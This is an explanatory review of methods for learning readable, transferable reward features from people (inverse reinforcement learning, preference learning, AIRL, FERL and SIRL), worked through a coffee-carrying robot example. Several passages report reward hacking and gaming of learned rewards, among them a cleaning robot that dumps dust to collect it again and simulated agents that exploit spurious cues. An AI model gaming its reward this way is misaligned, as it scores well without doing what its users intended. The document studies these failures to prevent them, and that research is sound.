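# Explainable AI methods for learning interpretable reward features

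## What reward features are and what makes them readable and reusable

A reward function assigns a number to a state, an action or a whole course of behaviour, and a learning agent tries to maximise that number. An engineer can write the reward function for a board game by hand. This mostly fails for a household robot or a chatbot, because people care about many things at once and find it hard to list them all. Researchers therefore usually learn the function from people and call the result, often a neural network, a reward model. Reward features are the measurable aspects of a situation or an answer on which the reward depends, such as the distance between a robot's arm and a laptop or the number of errors in a chatbot's reply.

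Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make AI systems' computations understandable to people. Researchers who apply it to reward features want each feature to be interpretable, or readable, meaning that a person can state what it means and predict its effect on the score. They also want the features to transfer, meaning that a feature or a reward stays accurate on tasks, environments or people absent from training. Readable features sometimes transfer, but not always.

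### Learning a reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, while preference learning infers one from people's choices between behaviours or answers. A robot could instead copy the demonstrator's actions without learning a reward. But Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that a copied policy records which action goes with which situation, not why the action was good. A robot with a learned reward can work out new behaviour in a room it has never seen.

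The simplest reward function, and still a very common one, is linear:

R = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

Here φ is the list of feature values for a behaviour and θ is the list of weights. Each weight determines how strongly its feature affects the reward and in which direction.

To learn from choices, one also needs an assumption about how people choose. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, use the standard one, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

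P(B chosen over A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Learning then means searching for the weights that make people's actual choices most probable. A ranking of five behaviours supplies ten such choices, one for each pair. Maximum-entropy IRL, a popular version of IRL, makes nearly the same assumption. It takes the probability that a demonstrator follows a given path to be proportional to the exponential of the reward along it. When there are only two paths, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) builds on this version of IRL.

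In an invented example, a robot carries coffee across an office. Its user cares about keeping the cup upright, staying away from the laptop and taking a short path, with weights of 1, 2 and 1 respectively. Each of these features runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Cup upright (weight 1) | Distance from laptop (weight 2) | Short path (weight 1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
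| Route B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

Route B's reward is 0.9 higher than Route A's, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of about 0.71 that the user picks B. The model allows for slips and changes of mind, so somebody with exactly these weights still picks A about 29 times in 100. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the upright-cup feature, which has the same value on both routes, cancels out. The robot therefore learns nothing about that feature's weight, however often the user chooses between A and B. If the laptop feature is missing from the list, A has the higher reward, 1.8 to 1.5.

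### From hand-written features to deep networks

In early IRL, engineers chose the features and the algorithm only had to find the weights. With a short, well-chosen list of features, a few demonstrations are enough, anyone can read the weights, and, as Wulfmeier and colleagues point out, a reward learned in one scenario can transfer to another that has the same features. But no designer can list in advance everything that users will care about. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) gives the example of a coffee-making robot whose user may care about the coffee's brand and flavour, the cup's orientation and its distance from obstacles, while another user will care about something else.

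In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) automated part of feature design. Their algorithm, FIRL, starts from a large pool of simple components, many of them irrelevant, and combines the relevant ones into logical conjunctions. They tested it on a highway-driving task with two expert drivers, a "lawful" one and an "outlaw" who avoided speeding near police cars. A weighted sum of "fast" and "police nearby" cannot express the outlaw's habit, because it gives speed the same value whether or not police are nearby. Adding the conjunction "fast and police nearby" as a feature with a negative weight captures it.

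On the lawful driver, FIRL mispredicted the expert 22.9% of the time, compared with 27.0% for maximum margin planning, a linear method, and 42.7% for a random baseline. The methods differed far more in how they drove. The expert's average speed was 2.41, FIRL's was 2.31, and the linear method's was 1.07. In another comparison, Levine and colleagues gave a rival method a relevant speed feature. It matched the expert's average speed but still sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which suggests that a learned reward shouldn't be judged by one summary number.

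FIRL outputs the features it constructs along with the reward, and Levine and colleagues state that a user can transfer the reward to any new environment where the component features are still meaningful. They filmed the learned drivers on a stretch of highway that was not used in training. The figures above do not separate results on new road from results on old road, so they are better evidence that FIRL identifies relevant features than that its rewards transfer. Bobu and colleagues note that the method suits only discrete states, that engineers still have to supply the components, and that the reward must be expressible as logical conjunctions.

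A year later, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) loosened the last of these limits. It used a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting flexible curves, to model the reward as a nonlinear function of the features while still estimating how relevant each feature was. The drawback is that computation grows with the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the reward.

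Deep networks reduced that burden and, in some settings, removed the need for component features. Wulfmeier and colleagues repeatedly update a network that assigns a reward to every state. In each round, a planner works out how an agent would behave under that reward. The algorithm then compares how often the demonstrator and the simulated agent visit each state, and passes the difference back through the network to adjust its parameters. The old linear method is the special case in which the network has a single linear output. The network can also learn spatial features from raw input if it has wider convolutional layers, which process patches of neighbouring cells together, and the states lie on a regular grid. The method matched earlier ones on an existing benchmark and beat them on a new one in which the reward varied sharply from place to place, although the paper describes both benchmarks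 as strongly simplified.

The parameters of a deep network have no names, so nobody can read off "laptop distance: 2". The network also has to learn the features and how to combine them at the same time, from demonstrations people gave to show the task. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup while keeping it away from a laptop. From one demonstration, the robot could equally well infer that she wants the cup upright or prefers curved paths. Many reward functions fit, and telling them apart takes a large and varied set of demonstrations. The network can therefore learn a spurious feature, one that merely correlated with reward in the training data.

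### Misaligned representations and the four criteria

Hand-written lists and deep networks can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the coffee robot has no laptop feature and watches its user choose route B 71 times in 100. Both routes keep the cup equally upright, so the only feature that differs is path shortness, where B scores 0.6 and A scores 0.9. To explain the choices, B's reward must exceed A's by 0.9, so the weight on path shortness has to be −3. This reward fits the choices in the training office perfectly, but it favours detours, so the robot takes the longest way round in a room with no laptop.

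In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) call the underlying problem representation misalignment, meaning that the robot's learned representation of the task fails to capture the human's. The person chooses using her own features, but the robot interprets her choice as though she had used the robot's. They connect this with reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. They use the old example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for each bit of dust it collects, and so dumps the dust out and sweeps it up again, because its reward has a feature for dust collected but none for dust added to the floor.

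After reviewing more than 100 robotics papers, Bobu and colleagues propose a measure of how well two representations align:

alignment = − min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ(robot) − φ(human)‖² − λ · dim φ(robot)

The formula adds up, over all situations, the squared errors from translating the robot's feature values into the person's with the best available linear map F. It then adds a penalty, set by λ, for each dimension the robot uses. A smaller total means better alignment. The formula comes from four requirements, which Dennler and colleagues call complete, simple, minimal and explainable.

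A complete feature set captures everything relevant to what the person wants. The coffee robot's feature set is incomplete without a laptop feature, because no translation of cup angle and path length will give the distance to a laptop that could be anywhere. A simple feature set needs only a linear translation. A complicated translation would take many labelled examples to fit, and a person has to provide them. Dennler and colleagues interpret simplicity slightly differently, as the ability of a linear reward on top of the features to reproduce a person's preferences. The penalty term is there to keep the feature set minimal, because each surplus dimension could correlate with the reward by accident.

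The formula has no term for explainability. Bobu and colleagues expect explainability to follow with almost no extra work, because a robot that can translate its features into human ones can show people examples along with the translation. They add that the translation must itself be understandable, for instance in words or pictures. Their expectation seems somewhat optimistic, because fitting the translation requires the person's own feature values, and the difficulty of obtaining those is most of the original problem.

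The criteria also conflict. Raw camera images contain all the information, but nobody can read a reward defined on them. A set of named features is highly readable but probably incomplete. Embeddings, the short lists of numbers that a network learns jointly, are compact by design, but they may hold the wrong information, and Bobu and colleagues rate them as readable at most to the system's designer. Graphs of named objects and relations are readable but take a lot of work to build. Overall, Bobu and colleagues find that more structure improves alignment but requires more human effort. Images remain a difficult case. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) observes that earlier methods for aligning features with user feedback mostly relied on hand-defined features or on low-dimensional states such as positions.

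### Readable features that do not transfer, and the reverse

A feature can be readable without being reusable. "Short path" and its weight of −3 are both easy to understand, but the reward still fails in the next room. Similarly, if the laptop always stood at the left end of the desk during training, the robot might learn to value distance from the left end. Anybody can understand that feature, but it becomes useless when the user moves the laptop.

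Features can also be reusable without being readable. Dennler and colleagues let 25 people design signals (videos, sounds and head movements) for a small robot that finds lost objects, and recorded which options each person stopped to try out. From these records they trained a network that describes every signal by 128 numbers. They then asked 42 other people to rank signals, and used the numbers to predict rankings they had held back. For videos and sounds, a version of these features predicted the new people's choices better than any of the alternatives, although none of the 128 numbers has a name. The researchers tested explainability by measuring how close a person's favourite signal lay to some signal from the first group. This measure is useful for explaining by example, but it doesn't show what a given number stands for.

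Dennler and colleagues reused only the features from the first group and fitted a new reward for each person in the second. The difference between reusing features and reusing a reward matters for any claim of transfer, as the coffee robot shows. A second user, who hates cold coffee, might put a weight of 5 on the short path. Route A would then beat route B, 5.8 to 5.5. The three features serve both users equally well, but the robot would misjudge the second user's preferences if it used the first user's reward.

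### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

One way to get a readable reward is to build it from readable parts, as in the linear coffee reward and FIRL's conjunctions. The explanation is then the computation itself, so it is automatically faithful, meaning that it describes what the reward model actually computes. The other way is to train whatever model predicts best and explain it afterward. This doesn't restrict the model, but someone has to check that the explanation is faithful, because a plausible explanation may not be. Bobu and colleagues argue that designers should build interpretability in from the start rather than leave it until deployment.

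A reward made of readable features can still be explained in different ways. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) sorts these into two families. Feature-space explanations present features and weights. For the coffee robot, this could mean the full list, only the most important entry (laptop distance, 2), or an abstraction that merges the upright cup and the laptop distance into "risk of a spill". Policy-space explanations present behaviour, such as the best and worst routes under the reward, or the agent's actions at moments when a mistake would have serious consequences. A variant breaks the value of each action into the contributions from each part of the reward.

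The full list of features and weights is the most direct and complete of these explanations, but Sanneman and Shah give several reasons why it may fail. People cannot hold a long list of features in mind, and a deep network's features may mean nothing to them. Even someone who understands every feature and weight may be unable to predict what the robot will do. Sanneman and Shah suggest explaining the reward through its features when these are few and clear, and through the robot's behaviour when the features are unreadable.

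Sanneman and Shah's interest in the question comes from teaching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes value learning as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. The best strategy includes active teaching, in which the human sometimes acts differently than she would alone in order to give the robot more information. To teach well, she needs to know what the robot has understood so far. Sanneman and Shah doubt that people can keep track of this unaided, so they would have the agent report it.

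Sanneman and Shah (2023) named the idea in *Transparent Value Alignment*, and Sanneman (2023) develops it in an MIT doctoral thesis of the same title. The thesis divides alignment into two components, agreement on features and weights and agreement on behaviour. The agent infers a reward from its teacher and explains what it has learned, and the teacher uses that explanation to choose what to teach next. This loop distinguishes the proposal from most explainable AI. In existing systems, according to Yuan et al. (2022), user input shapes the explanations but rarely changes how the system makes its decisions.

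This would suit the misled coffee robot, whose report would include the line "short path: −3". Its user, who doesn't want her coffee to arrive more slowly, would see at once that something was wrong and would probably think of the laptop. If the robot had only 128 unnamed numbers, it could still show her the long detour it plans to take through an empty room. She would know that it had learned something wrong, but she would have to guess what.

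## Why learned features fail on new tasks

The coffee robot in the previous section learned to favour detours because it had no laptop feature. Adding the feature does not guarantee a reward that works in a new office, because many rewards may still fit the training data, including some that are badly wrong.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the robot now has one feature for distance from the laptop and another for how far to the right its arm passes. Throughout training, the laptop stands at the left end of the desk, so the two features take the same value on every route. The user's real weights are 2 for distance from the laptop and 0 for keeping right, but any two weights that add up to 2 give each of these routes the same reward, including 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. The robot therefore cannot work out from her choices in this office which weights are hers.

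Then someone moves the laptop to the right end. One route passes on the left (laptop distance 0.8, rightness 0.2) and another on the right (laptop distance 0.2, rightness 0.8), and they are otherwise equal. Under the user's real weights, the left route scores 1.2 higher, so the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of about 0.77 that she picks it. A robot with weights of 0 on laptop distance and 2 on rightness ranks the right route higher and carries the coffee over the laptop.

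More data from the same office would not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several rewards often fit demonstrations or comparisons equally well, even with infinite data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) proves a version for linear rewards that explains where the ambiguity comes from. A change to the weights alters no comparison in an environment if it is perpendicular to every difference in feature values between two routes possible there. In the training office, each difference has equal entries for the laptop and for rightness, so adding 1 to one weight and subtracting 1 from the other is such a change. If a second environment allows a new kind of difference, some reward that fits the first environment perfectly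 will misrank two routes in the second.

The proof must use weights that are far enough off for this to happen. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, which are also wrong, the robot still passes the moved laptop on the correct side. Ambiguity therefore makes failure possible, but whether the robot fails depends on which of the fitting rewards the algorithm picks.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a well-known video-game case that looks similar. In CoinRun, the coin is always to the right during training, and agents can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. However, these agents receive the true reward throughout training, so the fault lies in their learned behaviour. To test a learned reward, researchers need to train a new agent on it in the new environment, because an old agent might fail there even if the learned reward is correct.

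### Rewards that absorb their environment

A learned reward can also have the dynamics of its training environment built into it, meaning the way actions lead from one state to the next. The standard example is potential shaping:

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and lands in state s'. The potential Φ attaches an arbitrary number to each state, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 by which the agent shrinks rewards for each step it has to wait. Over a long run, the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it again on departure. With the discounting included, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

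Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot change where it starts, so shaping changes the total reward of every policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Researchers therefore cannot tell from demonstrations of good behaviour whether a reward contains shaping.

The shaping bonus cancels out as long as it depends on the state the agent actually reaches. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) explains that this can fail when the learned reward depends only on the state and action, because the reward then encodes where that action led during training. Suppose that turning left at the office door leads through a hallway to the desk, and turning right leads to a cupboard. Give the hallway a potential of 10 and everything else 0, with γ at 0.9. Turning left earns a bonus of 9,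 and leaving the hallway one step later brings a penalty of 10, which discounts to 9, so the two cancel. In an office with the two doors swapped, turning left still earns 9, but it now leads to the cupboard, where no penalty follows. Turning right earns nothing and still leads to a discounted penalty of 9 on leaving the hallway. The shaping therefore favours the cupboard by 18, which is enough to outweigh a modest reward for delivering the coffee.

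Fu and colleagues proposed adversarial IRL (AIRL) to remove the shaping. AIRL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator and, at the same time, a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's. The classifier computes

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The function g is the reward to keep. The function h has the form of a potential, so it can take up the shaping that would otherwise end up in g, and the researcher discards it after training.

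Fu and colleagues prove that, under fairly strict conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant and so remains valid under any change of dynamics. The demonstrator must behave optimally, the training environment must be deterministic, and both the true and the learned reward must depend only on the state. A user's reward meets this last condition if it depends only on cup angle and laptop distance, but not if it also penalizes strong motor commands, which are actions. The environment must also be "decomposable", meaning that a chain of links connects every pair of states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state.

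In a small artificial environment with 16 states, the version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward. An agent trained on that reward behaved optimally after Fu and colleagues changed where the actions led, while a version whose reward also depended on actions did little better than random. They then disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. An agent trained on the transferred reward crawled forward on its hind legs and scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for a policy copied from the intact ant and 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted one 1839.8.

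Later work found problems with the decomposability condition. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that an environment with only one available action can satisfy it, although watching an expert there reveals nothing about the reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) leaves open whether standard benchmarks such as Atari games satisfy it. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases that satisfy it but where AIRL still fails, and proposes instead that the matrix of transition probabilities, minus the identity matrix, must have a rank one below the number of states. This means that a constant must be the only potential whose expected value never changes from one step to the next. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues from random matrix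 theory that large environments meet this condition naturally, but the argument may not hold for real environments such as offices, where the layout of doors and walls is not random.

### Preference data and the wrong cue

Even when the data contain enough information to identify the right reward, a flexible network may learn a different one. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch. They recorded behaviours of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert agent, and used a hand-written true reward to pick the better of two behaviours. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 such comparisons, then trained a new agent on that reward.

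| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave the failing agents higher scores than the successful ones (45.0 against 3.4 on the reaching task), so poor training of the agents cannot explain the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded behaviours brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, which keeps decreasing below zero after the spoon passes the mouth, so the agent moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, high joint speeds were weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. The agent trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun far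 faster than anything in that data.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a lot in the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading cue there was a relevant feature in the wrong form. Somebody checking a list of features would probably approve of "difference between spoon and mouth" and would see the danger only if they noticed the sign.

Other results from Tien and colleagues suggest that held-out accuracy is a poor guide to behaviour. When they added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. In a feeding experiment, hiding the food's position from the reward model cut success from 97% to 4%, although an agent trained on the true reward could still learn to feed the patient without that information. Agents kept failing at itch scratching even after the researchers supplied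 more data, larger networks and perfect preferences. Performance rose sharply only when they added a feature, "scratched", which recorded whether the robot had completed the motion. Good high-level features can evidently make a large difference, but the researchers had to write this one themselves. The labels were also synthetic, so the study doesn't measure how often real people's choices cause the same problems.

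More recent methods try to supply the missing information about causes. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must pick a box large enough for toys. In the comparisons used to train it, the large box is always red and the small one always blue. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each choice, such as "it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward network represents behaviours. Training then encourages the network to base the choice on the part of the representation that lies along that direction, and discourages it from using the rest. The researchers tested the reward with the colours swapped, and on a new task that shared reasons with the training tasks. They report up to 1.5 times the baselines' reward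 accuracy under such shifts and twice their performance on new tasks. A test like the colour swap is still needed to show that the direction derived from the reason tracks size.

Reward models for language can similarly learn to score answers by their length and style. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors that should determine the reward from those that merely accompany it, and aims to make the score insensitive to the accompanying factors. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to identify the qualities that should matter in an answer, then trains the reward model on pairs of answers that differ in one such quality and on pairs labeled "tie" that differ only in irrelevant ways. This raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%.

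### New objects, tasks, dynamics and users

A reward that still works after one kind of change can fail after another, so a claim that a reward "transfers" means little unless the reader knows what changed.

| What is new | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Objects | Break a pairing that held in training, such as red with large, and see whether the reward still ranks behaviours correctly |
| Task | Hold out an entire task and collect no new preferences for it |
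| Dynamics | Change what actions do, train a new agent on the learned reward, and score its behaviour with the true reward |
| User | Hold out people, and report separately how well the features and the complete reward work for them |

For objects and tasks, training an agent on the reward is also worth doing, because Tien and colleagues' models ranked recorded behaviours well but still led to bad ones. Objects and dynamics overlap a little, since moving a wall changes both the scene and the result of a step. The disabled ant is a clean test of new dynamics, and ReCouPLe's held-out task tests new tasks, but neither involves new users. The robot-signal study in the previous section did involve new users, but it tested only the features on them, not a complete reward.

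Researchers also have to choose how to add up the results. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the worst case over a set of dynamics P:

max over P of [V_P(best policy for the true reward) − V_P(best policy for the learned reward)]

V_P is the value of a policy under dynamics P, and both terms use the true reward. The expression in brackets is the regret, the reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. Larian and colleagues average the regret over environments instead, which is easier to estimate but could hide a failure in a single environment, such as the one office where the robot spills coffee on the laptop.

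### Teaching in several environments

Training in one environment can't generally guarantee transfer to another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for a wide class of assumptions about how the demonstrator behaves, and shows that shaping also rules out a guarantee when only the discount factor changes. Two environments may be enough, however. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), demonstrations from two experts who share a reward but act under sufficiently different dynamics allow transfer to any dynamics, while those from a single expert allow transfer only when the dynamics change slightly. A few demonstrations with the laptop on the right would help the coffee robot more than thousands with it on the left.

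Larian and colleagues ask how a teacher should choose the environments. Each piece of feedback rules out some weights, and which ones it can rule out depends on the routes the environment allows. Their method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), first lists every constraint on the weights that feedback in the training environments could produce. It then repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most uncovered constraints, and afterwards chooses individual pieces of feedback within the selected environments in the same greedy way.

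The best kind of feedback depends on how many queries are available. With only five, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because each one implies that the chosen actions are better than all the alternatives along the way. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the possible rewards more than demonstrations do, because they can also rank two bad routes against each other, which demonstrations of good behaviour never do.

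The tests used 50 small grid worlds and 50 mazes with lava, and held out ten of each. On the held-out environments, HSCOT's regret was zero in the grid worlds and close to zero in the lava mazes. A teacher that picked the same amount of feedback at random left substantial regret, even though it used slightly more environments. For instance, it used 5.2 on average for demonstrations in the grid worlds, compared with 4.3 for HSCOT. Variety alone was therefore not enough, and the teacher had to find environments and queries that distinguished between the remaining candidate rewards.

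Villin and colleagues drop the assumption that the teacher already knows the reward. Their learner cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations in the environments where they would most reduce the remaining uncertainty relevant to transfer. They report that it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with, and that its rewards generalised best to unseen dynamics.

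Both methods assume a known list of features and a linear reward. They can separate "avoid the laptop" from "keep right" only when both are on the list, because they cannot add missing features. HSCOT also needs an ideal teacher who knows the true weights and can work out the consequences of every query, which no ordinary user can do. Readable features might partly make up for the lack of such a teacher, since a user who saw "keep right: 2" would know to move the laptop and demonstrate again.

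### The case for large opaque reward models

One could also train a large network on so many tasks and scenes that most accidental correlations no longer hold, without trying to interpret its features. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) follows this strategy with a reward model built on a vision-language model of about four billion parameters. Given a video and an instruction, the model estimates progress at each frame and predicts whether the task has succeeded. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better. Its training data contain over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts.

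Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 new recordings from three institutions, with six embodiments (counting human hands), three of which were absent from training. They measured how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. On this measure, 1 is a perfect ordering and −1 a reversed one. Robometer scored 0.64, and the best earlier model scored 0.50. A version trained only to predict progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons between videos raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

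Liang and colleagues also used Robometer's rewards to improve an existing policy on a physical robot arm. Success on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes. With the rival reward model it reached 55%, partly because that model often gave the highest score for handling the wrong object. This is stronger evidence of transfer to new scenes, robots and tasks than any of the grid-world studies provide. Robometer does not use a list of named features, so this kind of transfer does not require a readable reward.

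The results are less direct evidence on whether anyone needs to read the features, because the experiments measured rankings and robot performance and did not compare Robometer with an equally well-trained model that had readable features. Its designers guarded by hand against wrong cues they could foresee. They cut all videos to the same number of frames so that the model could not use length as a sign of quality, and they included videos paired with the wrong instruction so that competent movement alone would receive no reward. Designers can't guard this way against cues they haven't thought of, and those cues are harder to find in a model without readable features.

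Robometer also measures less than the coffee user cares about. It estimates progress on an instruction, and "bring me the coffee" does not mention the laptop. A route that passes over the laptop and ends with the cup on the desk would presumably get a full progress score. She could add the laptop to the instruction once she noticed the problem, but she could not tell from a high progress score that it left the laptop out.

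## Learning features from human input made for the purpose

The coffee user could also teach the robot what "near the laptop" means before teaching it any task. A robot that learns only from demonstrations or choices between routes has to learn features and weights at the same time, so some researchers have it learn them separately. They first collect human input about the features alone, then learn the weights from a few ordinary demonstrations or choices.

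### Teaching one feature at a time

In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which Bobu and colleagues published in full in 2022, a person teaches the robot one feature at a time by giving a few "feature traces". For each trace, she places the robot's arm where the feature is strongest, for example directly above the laptop, and moves it steadily to where the feature is absent. She repeats this in different directions and from different heights. Scoring thousands of arm positions by hand would take far too long, and people are unreliable at assigning such scores.

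The person giving a trace never states numerical feature values, but every earlier position in the trace should have a higher value than every later one. A trace of 31 positions, the average length in the experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650. A neural network φ learns to assign each state s a value so that the values predict the order within each pair. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to feature values instead of rewards, gives the probability P(s above s′) that s has the higher value.

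Order within each trace doesn't guarantee that different traces use the same scale, so the training loss has a second part:

L = −Σ log P(s above s′) − λ Σ [log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]

The first sum runs over the ordered pairs. The second runs over pairs of starting points and pairs of end points from different traces, and is smallest when the network gives both members of a pair the same value. λ sets the balance between the two sums. If a trace has to start where the feature is only half present, the person can indicate this with a percentage.

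The algorithm then adds the finished feature to the reward. In the offline version, the person teaches every feature this way and then gives a few demonstrations, from which maximum-entropy IRL finds the weights. In the online version, the robot already has some features, and the person pushes its arm during a task. The algorithm compares her push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If hers was much less efficient, she was probably correcting something the robot has no feature for, and the robot asks for traces. The new feature starts with a weight of 0, which the algorithm then adjusts using the original push. A push that moved the coffee away from the laptop would make the weight on "closeness to laptop" negative.

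### What the FERL experiments found

An expert first taught six features to a Jaco robot arm with seven joints. Bobu and colleagues tested each feature on 10,000 positions from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and closeness to the laptop. In one test, the learned laptop feature still resembled the true one well when the laptop stood in places it had never been during training. This is direct evidence of transfer under the kind of change that made the coffee robot fail. The network learned only the rough outline of a more complicated feature, which penalised passing between two objects. It also had trouble when it received positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated. The researchers therefore gave it only one or the other, which meant that a person still had to decide which raw inputs were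 relevant.

The main comparison was with deep IRL, which learned a reward network from demonstrations. With two features known and one missing, FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data, and deep IRL did not improve steadily as it received more demonstrations. The offline tests started with no features at all:

| True reward depends on | Most input for FERL | Most input for deep IRL | Closer to the true reward |
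|---|---|---|---|
| Table height | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations | FERL at first, but deep IRL also learned a good reward with enough data |
| Table height, laptop | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | FERL |
| Table height, laptop, closeness to a person | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | FERL |

The demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces, so deep IRL had at least as much data. The advantage was less clear in the robot's behaviour. When the researchers planned routes with the learned rewards, the difference across all three offline tasks was not significant, and it became significant only when they excluded the easiest task.

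Novices taught features less accurately than an expert did. Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out sessions with the real one. Their features had errors much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. When the robot lacked only one feature and a novice supplied it, the resulting reward beat deep IRL trained on expert demonstrations from the physical arm. When novices supplied all the features, FERL had no reliable advantage over deep IRL. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the mouse interface and the better data that deep IRL received, and they may be right. But teaching every feature from scratch is close to what a household user would have to do, and in this study an expert still provided the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights. The researchers also told participants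 which features to teach, so the study doesn't test whether people can teach a feature they notice only when the robot gets it wrong.

A FERL feature is readable in the sense that its teacher can name it. The robot can then report "closeness to laptop: −2". The network behind the name is still as opaque as any other, and the name is only as accurate as the traces. Participants looked at three-dimensional plots of their features and mostly judged that the robot had learned them correctly. Those whose features were more accurate than average were more confident, even before they saw the plots. This suggests that teachers have some sense of how well they taught, but nobody asked them to predict what the robot would do.

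### Similarity instead of names

Some concerns are difficult to teach with traces. A user who wants the robot to move "comfortably" around her may not know where a trace should begin. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead show a person three movements of the robot and ask which two are most alike, so the person doesn't have to teach each feature separately. Two coffee routes that both stay low and far from the laptop should count as alike even if they look quite different on the screen.

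A network φ turns each movement ξ into a short list of numbers, and the distance between two movements is the squared distance between their lists:

d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²

Training uses the triplet loss:

L(A, P, N) = max[d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0]

A and P are the two movements that the person paired, N is the odd one out, and α is a margin. If A is at a distance of 3 from P and 2 from N, and the margin is 1, the loss is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Training then moves P closer to A and N further away. The loss reaches zero once N is at least 1 further from A than P is. Because A and P are interchangeable, the algorithm adds the same loss with the two exchanged.

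Judgements of similarity ideally don't depend on what a person likes. Someone who wants the cup near the laptop and someone who wants it far away could both say that the same two routes are alike. Many people's answers can then train one shared feature space, and each user needs to supply only the choices used to learn her own reward from those features.

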